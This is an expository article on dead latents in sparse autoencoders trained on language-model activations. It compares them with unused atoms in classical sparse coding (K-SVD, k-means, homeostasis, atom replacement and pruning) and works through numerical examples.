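# Dead latents and atom revival in sparse coding and sparse autoencoders

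## Dictionaries, sparse codes and units that never fire

Sparse coding represents each data point, such as a small patch of a photograph, as a weighted sum of a few entries, called atoms, from a large dictionary that an algorithm learns from the data. Vision researchers developed the method in the 1990s. More recently, researchers who study language models have applied it to activations, the numbers a model computes internally while it processes text. Their usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a neural network with one hidden layer. They hope that each of its hidden units, or latents, will stand for one concept the model represents, such as the text being in Arabic.

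In both sparse coding and sparse autoencoders (SAEs), part of the dictionary can go unused. A latent that stops responding to inputs is called a dead latent, and some large SAEs have lost most of their latents this way. Researchers in classical sparse coding had the same problem with idle atoms and found remedies. They also proved theorems about when an algorithm can find the right dictionary. It is unclear how many of these remedies and theorems apply to language models, or whether reviving dead latents gives a dictionary that covers more of what a model represents, including whatever matters for safety.

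### The sparse model

Let y be a data point made of m numbers. A dictionary D has n columns, and each column is an atom: a direction in the same m-dimensional space, usually of length one. The sparse model is

y ≈ Dx = x₁d₁ + x₂d₂ + … + xₙdₙ,

where most of the coefficients x₁ to xₙ are zero. The list x is the sparse code of y. The atoms with nonzero coefficients form its support, and the part that the atoms fail to rebuild, y − Dx, is the residual.

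When the dictionary is known, the task is to make the residual as short as possible with at most k nonzero coefficients. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) note in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* that this problem is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known that solves every case exactly. Practitioners therefore rely on pursuit algorithms. Orthogonal matching pursuit adds one atom at a time, choosing the one that best matches the current residual. Basis pursuit replaces the count of nonzero coefficients with the sum of their absolute values, which is much easier to minimise. When the dictionary must also be learned, a typical algorithm alternates between computing codes for many data points and improving the atoms.

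A dictionary is overcomplete if it has more atoms (n) than the space has dimensions (m). Any m independent atoms are enough to write every data point exactly, but extra atoms allow codes with fewer nonzero coefficients. For example, photographs contain more kinds of edges, varying in position, angle and size, than a small patch has pixels. If the dictionary has an atom for each kind, a patch with two edges needs only two coefficients. With only m atoms, most edges have to be written as mixtures of many atoms. However, when n exceeds m, infinitely many codes can rebuild the same data point, and only the sparsity requirement selects one.

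### Three atoms in a plane

The smallest interesting case has two dimensions and three atoms 120° apart: d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−½, √3/2) and d₃ = (−½, −√3/2). Any two have an inner product of −½, and all three sum to zero.

The data point y = (−1, √3) has two nonzero coordinates on the ordinary axes, but it equals 2d₂, so the dictionary can represent it with one nonzero coefficient, using the code (0, 2, 0). Because the atoms sum to zero, the code (t, 2 + t, t) reconstructs y exactly for every value of t. For example, t = 1 gives (1, 3, 1) and t = −2 gives (−2, 0, −2). The sparsest code is the one with t = 0.

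*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this arrangement to show that a single pass can sometimes find the code without a search. The inner products of y with each atom are (−1, 2, −1). Replacing the negative values with zero gives (0, 2, 0), which is the correct code. This method works whenever y is a positive multiple of a single atom.

The single pass fails when atoms are active together. For y = d₁ + d₂, the inner products are ½, ½ and −1, so it returns (½, ½, 0), which has the correct support but half the correct magnitude. A pursuit algorithm that allows negative coefficients returns (0, 0, −1) because d₁ + d₂ = −d₃, so its code uses only the atom that did not contribute to y. If all three atoms are equally active, they sum to zero, and no method can distinguish the result from an input with no active atoms.

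### The sparse autoencoder

An SAE is a trainable version of the single pass. Its input y is the activation vector at one chosen place in a language model for one token, that is, a word or a piece of a word. The SAE computes

z = σ(W(y − b) + c) and ŷ = Dz + b.

The first formula is the encoder. Each row of W is the encoder direction of one latent, c holds one bias per latent, and b is a shared offset that the SAE subtracts at the start and adds back at the end. The second formula is the decoder. The columns of its matrix are the atoms, and the latent values z take the place of the sparse code x. A latent fires on a token when its value is above zero. Training adjusts these parameters by gradient descent to reduce the reconstruction loss ‖y − ŷ‖², the squared length of the residual.

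The function σ makes the code sparse. ReLU keeps positive values and turns negative ones into zero. This leaves too many latents active, so training with ReLU adds a penalty λ‖z‖₁, the sum of the latent values times a constant. The atoms then need a fixed length, because otherwise training could lower the penalty by growing the atoms and shrinking the values, as Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) explain in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. The penalty also pulls every active value towards zero. TopK avoids this because it needs no penalty; it keeps the k largest values for each input and sets the rest to zero. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) chose TopK because it fixes the number of active latents directly, and it gave them better reconstruction than ReLU at equal sparsity.

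| | Classical sparse coding | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Building block | Atom | Decoder direction of a latent |
| Source of the code | Pursuit algorithm, run afresh for each data point | Encoder: one matrix product, a bias, then ReLU or TopK |
| Sign of the coefficients | Positive or negative | Zero or positive |
| Learning | Alternates between codes and atoms | Gradient descent on encoder and decoder together |
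| Idle part | Unused atom | Dead latent |

The encoder is a weak substitute for pursuit, and its weakness is partly deliberate. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) tried several classical methods before choosing an SAE, partly because they had 8 billion activation vectors to train on. They also worried that an iterative algorithm might be strong enough to extract concepts that the language model itself cannot read from its activations. This second argument is plausible, but according to Shi and colleagues, a later group repeated it and left open whether it holds empirically.

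This weakness can leave a unit idle even when its atom is useful. A classical atom is one direction, but a latent has both an encoder direction and an atom, and the encoder can fail on its own. In the plane example, suppose the encoder directions equal the atoms and the third latent has a bias of −5, while no data point is longer than 2. For y = 2d₃ the encoder computes −1, −1 and 2 − 5 = −3, ReLU turns all three into zero, and the SAE reconstructs nothing. Yet the dictionary contains exactly the right atom, and a pursuit algorithm would find it in one step. Training doesn't correct the failure either. ReLU is flat below zero, so the reconstruction loss sends no gradient to the latent's encoder, and the atom receives none because the latent's value is zero. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, describe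 such units as stuck. They add that under TopK a latent can die even with positive values, if those values never rank among the k largest.

### More concepts than dimensions

All this assumes that a language model's activations follow the sparse model. The reason to think so is the superposition hypothesis, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) developed in detail. It holds that a network represents concepts (most papers call them features) as directions in its activation space, and that it stores more of them than the space has dimensions by letting the directions overlap.

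High-dimensional geometry makes this feasible. A space of m dimensions has only m mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular ones grows exponentially with m. Some overlap is unavoidable with more than m directions. Shi and colleagues review the Welch bound, which requires some pair among n unit directions in m dimensions to have an inner product of at least √((n − m)/(m(n − 1))) in absolute value. The bound is ½ for three directions in a plane, so the 120° arrangement is the best possible. For 4,096 directions in 512 dimensions, the bound is only about 0.04.

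Overlapping directions interfere with each other. In an example from *Math for AI safety* (2026), five concepts have directions pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon. When two neighbouring concepts are active, reading off one of them returns 1.31 instead of 1. If concepts are rarely active together, these errors are rare, and a nonlinear function can filter out some of the remaining interference. In their simplest case, Shi and colleagues store two concepts in a single number, one as +1 and the other as −1, each present independently with probability p. A ReLU readout is wrong only when both are present, so it explains a fraction 1 − p/(1 − p) of each concept's variance, or about 99% when p is 0.01. The best linear readout explains half, however rare the concepts are.

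Small networks, at least, find such arrangements in training. Elhage and colleagues trained a tiny network to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and reconstruct them through a ReLU. When the features were usually present, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the others. At 80% sparsity it stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it stored all five as a pentagon.

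The hypothesis is well motivated for real language models but less secure. Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear which of their results carry over from toy networks. Some concepts may not be single directions. For example, days and months appear to lie on circles, though that interpretation is contested. A working SAE also doesn't prove that its atoms are the model's own concepts. Shi and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Korznikov and colleagues in which SAEs whose directions had barely changed from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

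### From image patches to language models

In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, Olshausen and Field (1996) learned 192 atoms from 16 × 16 pixel patches of ten photographs of natural scenery in the American northwest. The atoms were small oriented edges, much like the patterns that simple cells in the visual cortex respond to. One of the sparsity penalties they tried, the absolute value of the coefficients, is used in ReLU SAEs today. The 192 atoms were fewer than the 256 pixels in each patch, but *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (Olshausen and Field, 1997) studied the case of more atoms than effective dimensions. SAEs also began with images. *Position* (2025) traces them to work by Coates and Ng (2011) and by Makhzani and Frey (2014), who introduced the TopK rule.

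Word vectors, which represent words as lists of numbers, connected sparse coding to language. Mikolov and colleagues found directions in these vectors for properties such as gender, so that "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives roughly "queen". Yun and colleagues (2021) then learned a sparse dictionary from all the layers of a language model at once. In 2023 Cunningham and colleagues, building on work by Sharkey and others, trained SAEs on models with 70 million and 410 million parameters. Also in 2023, Bricken and colleagues decomposed a layer of 512 neurons using SAEs with up to 131,072 latents. In 2024 Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4.

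### When a latent counts as dead

A latent is dead if it has not fired over a stated number of tokens, and alive otherwise. This number differs a good deal between groups. Gao and colleagues used 10 million tokens. Bricken and colleagues checked for latents that had not fired for 12,500 training steps of 8,192 activation vectors each, or about 102 million vectors in all. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) uses the last epoch, or the last full pass through the training data.

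These differences can change how many latents count as dead. A latent that fires on each token independently with probability one in ten million has a 37% chance of staying silent for 10 million tokens, and so of counting as dead. That chance is about one in 28,000 over 102 million tokens, and 99% over 100,000 tokens.

Bricken and colleagues found a whole cluster of latents this rare, with firing rates around one in ten million. Almost none had a recognisable meaning, and the group regarded some of them as dead in practice, although the count of dead latents missed them. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) reported that this cluster took up most of the dictionary in very wide SAEs. Conversely, larger dictionaries kept turning up rarer meaningful features, so a short window could count a latent as dead when it represents a real but uncommon concept. A figure for dead latents therefore means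 little without its window, and it is best read alongside the full distribution of firing rates.

The most obvious problem with dead latents is lost capacity. In an SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet, only about 12 million of the 34 million latents were alive. When Gao and colleagues used no countermeasures, they saw up to 90% of latents die, with substantially worse reconstruction and much wasted computation. Death rates vary widely between models, partly because of the activations themselves.

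Dead latents can also affect the latents that survive. Simon and colleagues point out that a dictionary of 32,000 latents with 70% dead can represent at most 9,600 concepts one by one, and that the survivors may each have to represent several, which would bring back the superposition that the SAE was meant to undo. A small calculation shows when sharing a latent improves reconstruction. Suppose two concepts occur equally often, one at a time and at equal strength, their unit directions have inner product r, and only one live latent is available to cover both. If the latent points at one concept, it reconstructs a total of 1 + r² units of squared length across the two when r is positive. If it points midway between them, it reconstructs 1 + r, which is more for any r between 0 and 1. When r is negative, covering one concept and dropping the other is better. The loss can therefore show up as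 a latent that mixes two concepts or as a missing concept, depending on r.

Dead latents are not always a defect, however. Bricken and colleagues wrote that ideally every latent would be either meaningful or completely dead, and a dictionary with more latents than there are concepts to find should have some left over. Nobody knows how many concepts the model represents, so it is hard to say whether the 22 million dead latents in the Claude dictionary were surplus or could have captured more concepts.

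## How classical algorithms handled unused atoms

Users of classical sparse coding also faced the doubt about surplus capacity, but with dictionaries of only a few hundred atoms. When an atom went unused, they could replace it with a new one, force all atoms into roughly equal use, or delete it. Each method relies on an assumption about how often the true atoms occur in the data, and fails when that assumption is wrong.

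### K-SVD step by step

The K-SVD algorithm (Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein, *K-SVD*, 2006) shows why an idle atom stays idle. Let the columns of Y be the data points and the columns of X their codes. The algorithm looks for the dictionary D and codes X that minimise ‖Y − DX‖², the sum of all squared residuals, with at most k nonzero coefficients in each code. Like other dictionary-learning algorithms, it alternates between computing the codes and updating the dictionary.

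The coding stage is ordinary pursuit with the dictionary held fixed. In the update stage, the algorithm goes through the atoms one at a time. For atom dⱼ it does the following:

1. It collects the data points whose codes give dⱼ a nonzero coefficient.
2. From each of these points it subtracts the contributions of all the other atoms. The remainder is the part that dⱼ has to explain.
3. It puts the remainders side by side in a matrix Eⱼ and finds the one direction, with one coefficient per data point, that reproduces Eⱼ with the smallest squared error.
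4. That direction becomes the new dⱼ, and the coefficients replace the old ones.

Step 3 finds a rank-one approximation, a matrix whose columns are all multiples of one vector. The singular value decomposition, the "SVD" in the name, solves this problem exactly. Each atom's update uses the atoms and coefficients already improved in the same sweep. When Aharon and colleagues instead updated all atoms in parallel, the solution was worse and typically took more than four times as many iterations.

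Step 1 keeps the codes sparse. If the approximation used all data points, the best coefficients would almost certainly all be nonzero, so every code would include dⱼ. However, the restriction also means that the set of data points using an atom can shrink but not grow during the update stage. An atom can gain data points only in the coding stage, when the pursuit algorithm selects it. If no code uses dⱼ, Eⱼ has no columns and dⱼ stays unchanged. Meanwhile, the atoms in use keep moving towards the data, which makes the pursuit algorithm less likely to ever select dⱼ.

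Other update rules also fail when an atom is unused. The older method of optimal directions computes the whole dictionary at once as D = YXᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹. An unused atom gives X a row of zeros, so XXᵀ has no inverse. Gradient methods leave an unused atom unchanged, as they do the atom of a silent latent. The algorithm in *Online Learning for Matrix Factorization and Sparse Coding* (2009), which processes data points as they arrive, divides each atom's update by the sum of its squared past coefficients, which gives zero divided by zero for an atom that no code has used.

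The convergence proof for that online algorithm also excludes unused atoms. It assumes that a matrix of accumulated coefficients has no eigenvalue near zero, and an unused atom gives the matrix an eigenvalue of exactly zero. A small penalty on the norm of the dictionary would restore the assumption and make the theorem apply, but the atom would still be useless. An unused atom contributes nothing to the rest of the objective, so the penalty would shrink it to length zero.

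### An idle atom in the plane

An idle atom can be a sign of bad training even when the dictionary has the right size. Suppose, for example, that the data points are unit vectors in the plane at 0°, 60° and 90°, in equal numbers. The dictionary has three atoms, currently at 0°, 75° and 135°, and each code may use one atom with a positive or negative coefficient.

The points at 0° use the first atom. The points at 60° and 90° both use the atom at 75°, with an inner product of cos 15°, or about 0.97. The atom at 135° has an inner product of at most 0.71 with any data point, so no point uses it. The update stage changes nothing, because 75° is already the best single atom for the points at 60° and 90°. K-SVD has therefore converged, and the points at 60° and 90° each lose 6.7% of their squared length, although three atoms could fit all the data perfectly.

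Moving the idle atom onto one of the data points at 90° makes all the points at 90° switch to it in the next coding stage. The old compromise atom keeps only the points at 60°, so the update stage rotates it to 60° and the error falls to zero.

Replacing the unused atom with the data point that has the largest residual always works in this example, because the largest residuals are at 60° and 90°. A random data point works two times in three, since one at 0° would only duplicate an existing atom. A random direction works one time in three, since it has to land within 15° of 60° or 90°. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is much less likely to work because it is nearly perpendicular to almost every data point.

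### The clean-up rules

Aharon and colleagues warned that K-SVD can get stuck in poor solutions of this kind, and they recommended two repairs. The first replaces any atom that the codes don't use "enough", relative to the number of atoms and data points. The replacement is the least well represented data point, rescaled to length one, where the measure of representation excludes the atom being replaced. The second repair applies when two atoms are too similar, meaning that their absolute inner product exceeds some threshold. It replaces one of them, again with the least well represented data point.

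Both repairs leave the thresholds to the user. Both also copy a whole data point, which is normally a mixture of several true atoms, so the new atom starts as a blend. (Later work by Karin Schnass draws replacements from residuals instead and lets the size of the dictionary adapt.)

*Online Learning for Matrix Factorization and Sparse Coding* reports that every dictionary learning technique sometimes produces atoms that are never or very seldom used, typically after a very bad initialisation. Common practice was to replace them with randomly chosen training points, rather than the least well represented one, and this solved the problem in most cases. For harder cases, the paper suggests starting with a weak sparsity penalty and raising it gradually, which lets more atoms take part in the codes early on, when their directions are still poor.

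Aharon and colleagues defended replacing rarely used atoms partly on the grounds that all atoms are equally important under their model. Their synthetic test made this true by construction. They generated 1,500 data points from a random dictionary of 50 atoms in 20 dimensions, combining three randomly chosen atoms in each point. Each true atom therefore appeared in about 90 points, and the count would rarely fall below 60 or rise above 120 by chance. A learned atom used by only five points in this data is almost certainly a mistake.

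Replacing rarely used atoms is riskier with real data. In their experiment on photographs of faces, the same group used 11,000 patches, 441 atoms and at most ten coefficients per patch. One atom, a constant grey patch that they fixed by hand, was used in every code. On average, an atom could be used in at most about 250 patches. If a true pattern occurs in one patch in a thousand, a perfect atom for it would be used in only 11 patches, and a rule that replaces atoms with less than a tenth of the average use would remove it. The patches with that pattern would then be poorly represented, so one of them might well become the next replacement atom, which the rule would remove again.

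Replacing an unused atom with the worst-represented point can also add noise to the dictionary, because a large residual can come from noise as easily as from missing structure. If an image patch contains a scratch or a faulty pixel, the new atom may copy it.

### How much replacement helps

Irofti (2016), in *The Effect of Atom Replacement Strategies on Dictionary Learning*, measured how much replacing atoms helps. His training set held 2,048 patches of 8 × 8 pixels, and each code used at most eight atoms. He ran K-SVD and three related algorithms for 50 iterations each, with dictionaries of 128 to 512 atoms, and averaged the results over ten runs.

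He found that once an atom stopped being used, the algorithm never used it again. This is an observation about his runs, not a rule of K-SVD, which allows a pursuit algorithm to select an unused atom again. It is consistent with the mechanism above, in which an unused atom stays the same while competing atoms improve.

Irofti then compared four ways of treating idle atoms. "None" leaves them in place. "Random" overwrites them with random directions. "Worst" overwrites each one with the worst-represented patch as soon as the update stage reaches it. "Post" also uses the worst-represented patches, but replaces all idle atoms together at the end of the update stage. The table gives K-SVD's final root-mean-square error per pixel.

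| Atoms | None | Random | Worst | Post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.0294 | 0.0267 | 0.0191 | 0.0194 |
| 192 | 0.0308 | 0.0270 | 0.0188 | 0.0188 |
| 256 | 0.0291 | 0.0240 | 0.0168 | 0.0167 |
| 384 | 0.0250 | 0.0185 | 0.0125 | 0.0119 |
| 512 | 0.0257 | 0.0177 | 0.0123 | 0.0110 |

With 512 atoms, replacing atoms after the update stage cuts the error from about 0.026 without replacement to about 0.011. The squared error, which K-SVD minimises, falls by 82%.

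Without replacement (the "None" column), quadrupling the number of atoms lowers the error by only 13%, and the error rises slightly from 128 to 192 atoms and from 384 to 512. With "Post", the same increase lowers the error by 43%. A dictionary of 128 atoms with replacement also has a lower error than one of 512 without it. So without replacement, most of the extra capacity was wasted when it could have been used to reduce the error.

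Replacing unused atoms with random directions helped K-SVD at every size, but much less than replacing them with badly represented patches. Irofti didn't test random training points, which practitioners commonly used as replacements. In the plane example, they fall between his two options, but that is weak evidence about photographs.

NSGK behaved differently from the other three algorithms. It updates atoms using the change in the dictionary and codes since the previous iteration. With 512 atoms and no replacement, its error was 0.0168, well below that of K-SVD. Replacing atoms immediately with the worst patch raised the error to 0.0180, while replacing them at the end of the stage lowered it to 0.0121. The timing of a replacement can therefore determine whether it raises or lowers the error, at least for an algorithm that uses the previous dictionary.

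A more serious limitation is that Irofti measured the error on the same patches he trained on, some of which had been copied into the dictionary. With 512 atoms there were only four patches per atom, so part of the improvement may be memorisation. The experiment shows that replacing idle atoms with better ones can lower the training error, but not how many of the new atoms describe patterns that recur in other photographs.

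### One atom per data point

The problem is easiest to see when each code may contain only one atom. If that atom's coefficient can take any value, K-SVD becomes a method for gain-shape vector quantisation, a compression technique that stores each data point as a direction and a strength. It becomes k-means clustering if the coefficient must equal one, with the atoms as cluster centres and each data point assigned to the nearest centre. No other atom contributes to the point, so the remainders in step 2 are the data points themselves, and the best new value for an atom is the mean of its points. An unused atom is an empty cluster, so its mean is undefined.

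Empty clusters are common when there are many dimensions and many clusters. Bradley, Bennett and Demiriz (2000), in *Constrained K-Means Clustering*, ran k-means on sparse web-browsing data with 300 dimensions. On average, 4.1 clusters (8%) ended up empty when they used 50, and 12.1 (12%) when they used 100.

They also explained why a solution with an empty cluster is stable. It can satisfy the standard conditions that any optimum must meet. A small movement of the empty centre changes neither the assignment of any point nor the total error, so the algorithm leaves the centre in place. Starting every centre on a data point prevents many empty clusters, because each centre then has at least one point nearby, but clusters with very few points can still occur.

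Bradley and colleagues prevented empty clusters, rather than repairing them afterwards, by requiring every cluster to hold a minimum number of points. The assignment step then becomes a network-flow problem, which specialised software can solve exactly. A constraint cannot improve the best possible solution, so they expected somewhat higher errors. But with modest minimums, the constrained algorithm often reached a lower error than ordinary k-means from the same starting centres. The unconstrained runs had evidently settled in poor solutions that the constraint ruled out.

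Large minimum sizes worsened the clustering by forcing distant points into the same cluster. On a set of 351 radar measurements, the constrained version still did better than the unconstrained one with five clusters and a minimum of 50 points each. With 20 clusters, it began to do worse at a minimum of ten, well below the 18 or so points per cluster that an equal division would give. A minimum on use can help training even when the real groups differ in size, as long as it is low enough not to distort them.

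Current software mostly replaces unused atoms. In the Python library scikit-learn, the code in *_k_means_common.pyx* moves each empty centre to one of the points farthest from their present centres and removes that point from its old cluster. This is the K-SVD rule in its simplest form. If every point already coincides with its centre, the code leaves the empty clusters alone. They are certain to be surplus in that case, because there are more clusters than distinct points and no error remains to reduce.

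The Java library Apache Commons lets users choose how to handle an empty cluster: start a new cluster at the farthest point, split the cluster with the largest variance, split the cluster with the most points, or report an error. The choice matters when a common pattern is also simple. If the largest cluster contains 10,000 identical points, it has no variance, so splitting it would fill the empty cluster without improving the fit.

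### Equalising use

Replacement happens only after an atom has failed. Other methods try to prevent the failure by adjusting the competition between atoms during training. Neuroscience inspired much of this work, and the adjustment is often called homeostasis, after the processes that keep a living system in balance.

In their 1996 experiment on image patches, Olshausen and Field already adapted the length, or gain, of each atom over time so that all coefficients had equal variance. An atom with unusually small coefficients became shorter, and one with large coefficients became longer.

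It is not obvious that shortening a neglected atom helps it. Perrinet (2010) argued in *Role of homeostasis in learning sparse representations* that a shorter atom has a higher relative chance of selection because it needs a larger coefficient to make the same contribution. But Aharon and colleagues, discussing another family of algorithms, observed that short atoms tend to be underused because their larger coefficients incur a higher penalty.

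A one-atom calculation shows how both effects can occur. Let an atom of length g point at a data point of length s, and let its coefficient x minimise ½(s − gx)² + λ|x|. The solution is x = s/g − λ/g² if gs is greater than λ, and zero otherwise. When gs is above 2λ, shortening the atom raises its coefficient, as Perrinet's argument requires. Between λ and 2λ, shortening lowers the coefficient, and below λ the atom is silent. Gain control can therefore strengthen an atom that responds to a strong signal, but under this penalty it makes a silent atom harder to activate. Olshausen and Field's published dictionary used a different penalty, log(1 + x²), which doesn't force small coefficients to exactly zero, so its atoms would have kept receiving small updates.

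Perrinet also explained the imbalance. When the atoms start out random, the first to improve tend to capture the most conspicuous features. The algorithm is then more likely to select them again, which trains them further. Gain control can't correct this in matching pursuit, a simpler relative of orthogonal matching pursuit, because matching pursuit ignores the atoms' lengths when choosing between them.

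Perrinet's alternative keeps a running record of the distribution of each atom's coefficients. For each new data point, it selects the atom whose coefficient ranks highest within that atom's own distribution. Suppose atom A usually has coefficients near 10 and atom B near 1. If a data point gives coefficients of 6 for A and 3 for B, ordinary matching pursuit selects A, but Perrinet's rule selects B because 3 is unusually high for that atom. Over many data points, every atom has about the same chance of being selected.

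He tested the rule with 324 atoms on the same kind of image patches that Olshausen and Field had used. When he switched the rule off during training, some atoms became broad or textured patterns instead of localised edges. He then coded 100,000 patches with each dictionary, using ordinary matching pursuit. The dictionary trained with the rule off gave slightly larger errors at the same number of coefficients. The difference was much larger when he reconstructed the coefficients only from the order in which the algorithm had selected the atoms, a test that favours dictionaries with uniform coefficients.

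For a fixed dictionary, Perrinet's rule reduces the error more slowly than ordinary matching pursuit because it doesn't always select the best match. Training with the rule still produced a better dictionary, which suggests that the run without it had ended in a poor solution. By the end of training, the atoms had similar distributions, so the rule had little effect and could be dropped.

Sandin and Martin-del-Campo (2016), in *Dictionary Learning with Equiprobable Matching Pursuit*, imposed equal use of atoms more bluntly. Their pursuit algorithm selects the best-matching atom as usual, but only from atoms that have not filled their quotas, and it stops when all quotas are full. They applied it to a rock song and a recording of zebra finches, using short waveforms as atoms that the algorithm could place at any point in the recording.

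With 32 atoms, ordinary matching pursuit had an entropy of 3.5 bits per selection on the music. Entropy measures how evenly the selections spread over the atoms, and 3.5 bits corresponds to about 11 atoms in equal use. Orthogonal matching pursuit reached 4.1 bits, or about 17 atoms. The quota gives the maximum of 5 bits by construction, so that number is no evidence of a better dictionary, but the reconstruction results are. The quota slowed learning at first, but after about 1,000 seconds of training audio, matching pursuit with a quota reconstructed the song more accurately than orthogonal matching pursuit without one. It also removed strong added noise better and took less computing time.

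Equalising how often atoms are selected assumes that the true atoms occur about equally often, or at least that the signal has enough structure to use every atom equally. Sandin and Martin-del-Campo considered the method sensible only when the dictionary has fewer atoms than the signal has independent components. A dictionary of 32 waveforms for a whole rock song easily meets this condition, since an atom that has not filled its quota of selections can always learn something else. When the dictionary is large enough, they preferred to give each component its own atom, which they did not expect equal selection to achieve.

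Requiring a dictionary to use its atoms equally often can duplicate a common pattern and remove a rare one. Suppose 90 of 100 data points have pattern A and the other 10 have a perpendicular pattern B, all of equal strength, and each code uses one atom. Two atoms fit the data perfectly if one represents A and the other B. But if each atom must serve 50 points, this arrangement forces 40 points with pattern A to use the B atom, which can't explain any part of them. Pointing both atoms at A gives a smaller error, because it loses only the 10 points with pattern B.

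A dictionary in which every atom is in use can be less complete than one with very uneven use. Strictly equal use is a poor target for data with a few common patterns and many rare ones. Mild balancing early in training is easier to defend, because it can help neglected atoms develop without fixing their final frequency of use.

### Deleting the idle atoms

The remaining option is to remove the idle atom. Bradley and colleagues described the reasoning for clusters. If the data do not support the requested number of clusters, letting some go empty is a desirable way to reduce that number. They called this argument heuristic and noted that it doesn't suit applications where the user already knows the right number or wants to compress a data set into a fixed number of clusters.

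Description-length methods choose the dictionary that gives the shortest complete description of the data, counting the bits for the atoms, the codes and the residuals. Keeping an atom shortens the description only if it saves more bits than it takes to store. An unused atom saves none, and it may also lengthen the codes, because selecting one of n equally likely atoms takes log₂ n bits.

For example, an atom of 64 numbers at 16 bits each takes 1,024 bits to store. If each use saves ten bits after subtracting the bits needed for its coefficient, the atom must be used at least 103 times to justify its storage. That is about 1% of the points in a dataset of 10,000, but only about one in 100,000 in a dataset of 10 million. The method therefore allows atoms to be used at unequal frequencies, but it sets a minimum frequency that falls as the dataset grows, so a pattern too rare to justify an atom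 in a small sample can justify one in a larger sample.

Bayesian methods do something similar by treating the size of the dictionary as unknown. A typical version starts with more atoms than are likely to be needed and gives each one its own probability of use. The prior, the assumption made before seeing any data, favours dictionaries in which most of these probabilities are close to zero. Atoms that explain enough of the data end up with higher probabilities despite the prior, and the user can drop the rest. Here too, a true atom that occurs only a few times in the training set may be lost because there is too little evidence for it.

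Both approaches can also delete an atom for the wrong reason. They compare only the atoms that training has found, and an idle atom may just be in a bad position. In the plane example, deleting the atom at 135° doesn't change the reconstruction, because no data point uses it. But the dictionary then has two atoms for three directions, and the compromise at 75° becomes permanent. Only a method that also proposes new atoms or splits existing ones could recover from this.

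Irofti's results show the same thing on real patches. He pointed out that removing abandoned atoms leaves the approximation unchanged and saves storage and computation. Yet with 512 atoms, replacing the abandoned ones with badly represented patches cut K-SVD's error by more than half. Any idle atom can be removed without loss, so being able to remove one is no evidence that the dictionary was too large. The better test is to replace the idle atom, continue training and measure the error on held-out data. If several well-chosen replacements fail to lower that error, the extra atom was probably unnecessary for patterns common enough to affect the average. The test is weak evidence about very rare patterns, which may hardly appear in the held-out data.

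## Doubled and merged atoms, and replacement from residuals

An atom can also be wasted even when it is used constantly. If two atoms converge to the same true direction, both appear in many codes, so a search for idle atoms misses the problem. The dictionary is then one atom short, and some other atom may have to represent two true directions at once. Schnass (2018), in *Dictionary learning*, examined how this state arises, why training doesn't correct it, and how the residuals can help repair it.

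### An even number of missing atoms

Schnass studied an algorithm called ITKrM, short for "iterative thresholding and K residual means". Like K-SVD, it alternates between codes and atoms, but its steps are cheaper. For each data point y it does the following:

1. It selects the k atoms with the largest absolute inner products with y. This step is called thresholding.
2. It finds the combination of these atoms closest to y and computes the residual.
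3. For each selected atom, it takes the residual plus the part of y that lies along that atom, flips the sign if the inner product was negative, and adds the result to a running sum.

After the last data point, ITKrM rescales each sum to length one and uses it as the new atom. From a random start, ITKrM usually finds 90% to 100% of the true atoms in synthetic data. It is most likely to miss some when the codes are very sparse and there is little noise.

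To see what goes wrong, Schnass ran a small experiment with 48 true atoms in 32 dimensions. The atoms were the 32 coordinate axes and 16 vectors spread evenly over all coordinates. Their coherence, the largest absolute inner product between two different atoms, was only 0.18. Each data point combined two atoms of nearly equal strength, with random signs and some noise. Schnass ran ITKrM from ten random starts, for 25 iterations each, with 20,000 fresh data points per iteration.

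Four runs recovered 46 of the 48 true atoms and six recovered 44, so each run missed either two or four. For every two missing atoms, the learned dictionary contained one true atom twice and one atom halfway between the two missing ones. A run with two missing atoms therefore had 45 correct single atoms, two copies of another true atom, and one merged atom.

### Why training stays there

Let t₁, t₂ and t₃ be three true atoms. The learned dictionary contains t₁ twice and has the merged atom (t₂ + t₃)/√2 in place of t₂ and t₃. Its other atoms are correct. For simplicity, suppose that t₂ and t₃ are perpendicular, that active atoms have coefficients of 1 or −1, and that there is no noise. The table shows how the result of thresholding depends on which of the three atoms are active. Other atoms may be active too.

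| Active | Selected by thresholding | Residual |
|---|---|---|
| None of the three | The correct atoms | Zero |
| t₁ | Usually both copies of t₁, which push out another active atom | Roughly the atom left out |
| t₂ or t₃ | The correct atoms, with the merged atom standing in | ±(t₂ − t₃)/2 |
| t₁ and one of t₂, t₃ | Both copies of t₁, but not the merged atom | Roughly t₂ or t₃ |
| t₂ and t₃, same sign | The merged atom and one arbitrary atom | Zero |
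| t₂ and t₃, opposite signs | Two arbitrary atoms, but not the merged atom | Roughly ±(t₂ − t₃) |

The merged atom gets almost all its updates from data points with either t₂ or t₃. When t₂ is active, the residual is (t₂ − t₃)/2 and the part of the data along the merged atom is (t₂ + t₃)/2, so the update adds exactly t₂. Likewise, points with t₃ add t₃. Both kinds are equally common, so the sum again points halfway between t₂ and t₃. A merged atom that had drifted towards t₂ would return to the middle in one iteration if thresholding still selected it for both.

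The two copies of t₁ stay in place because their errors cancel. When both copies enter a code, they displace another atom, which remains in the residual and pulls the copies towards it. But the displaced atom's coefficient is equally likely to have the same sign as t₁'s or the opposite sign, so the pulls average out over many data points. Schnass's argument depends on the two signs being nearly independent, which is plausible when t₁ is almost perpendicular to the other atoms.

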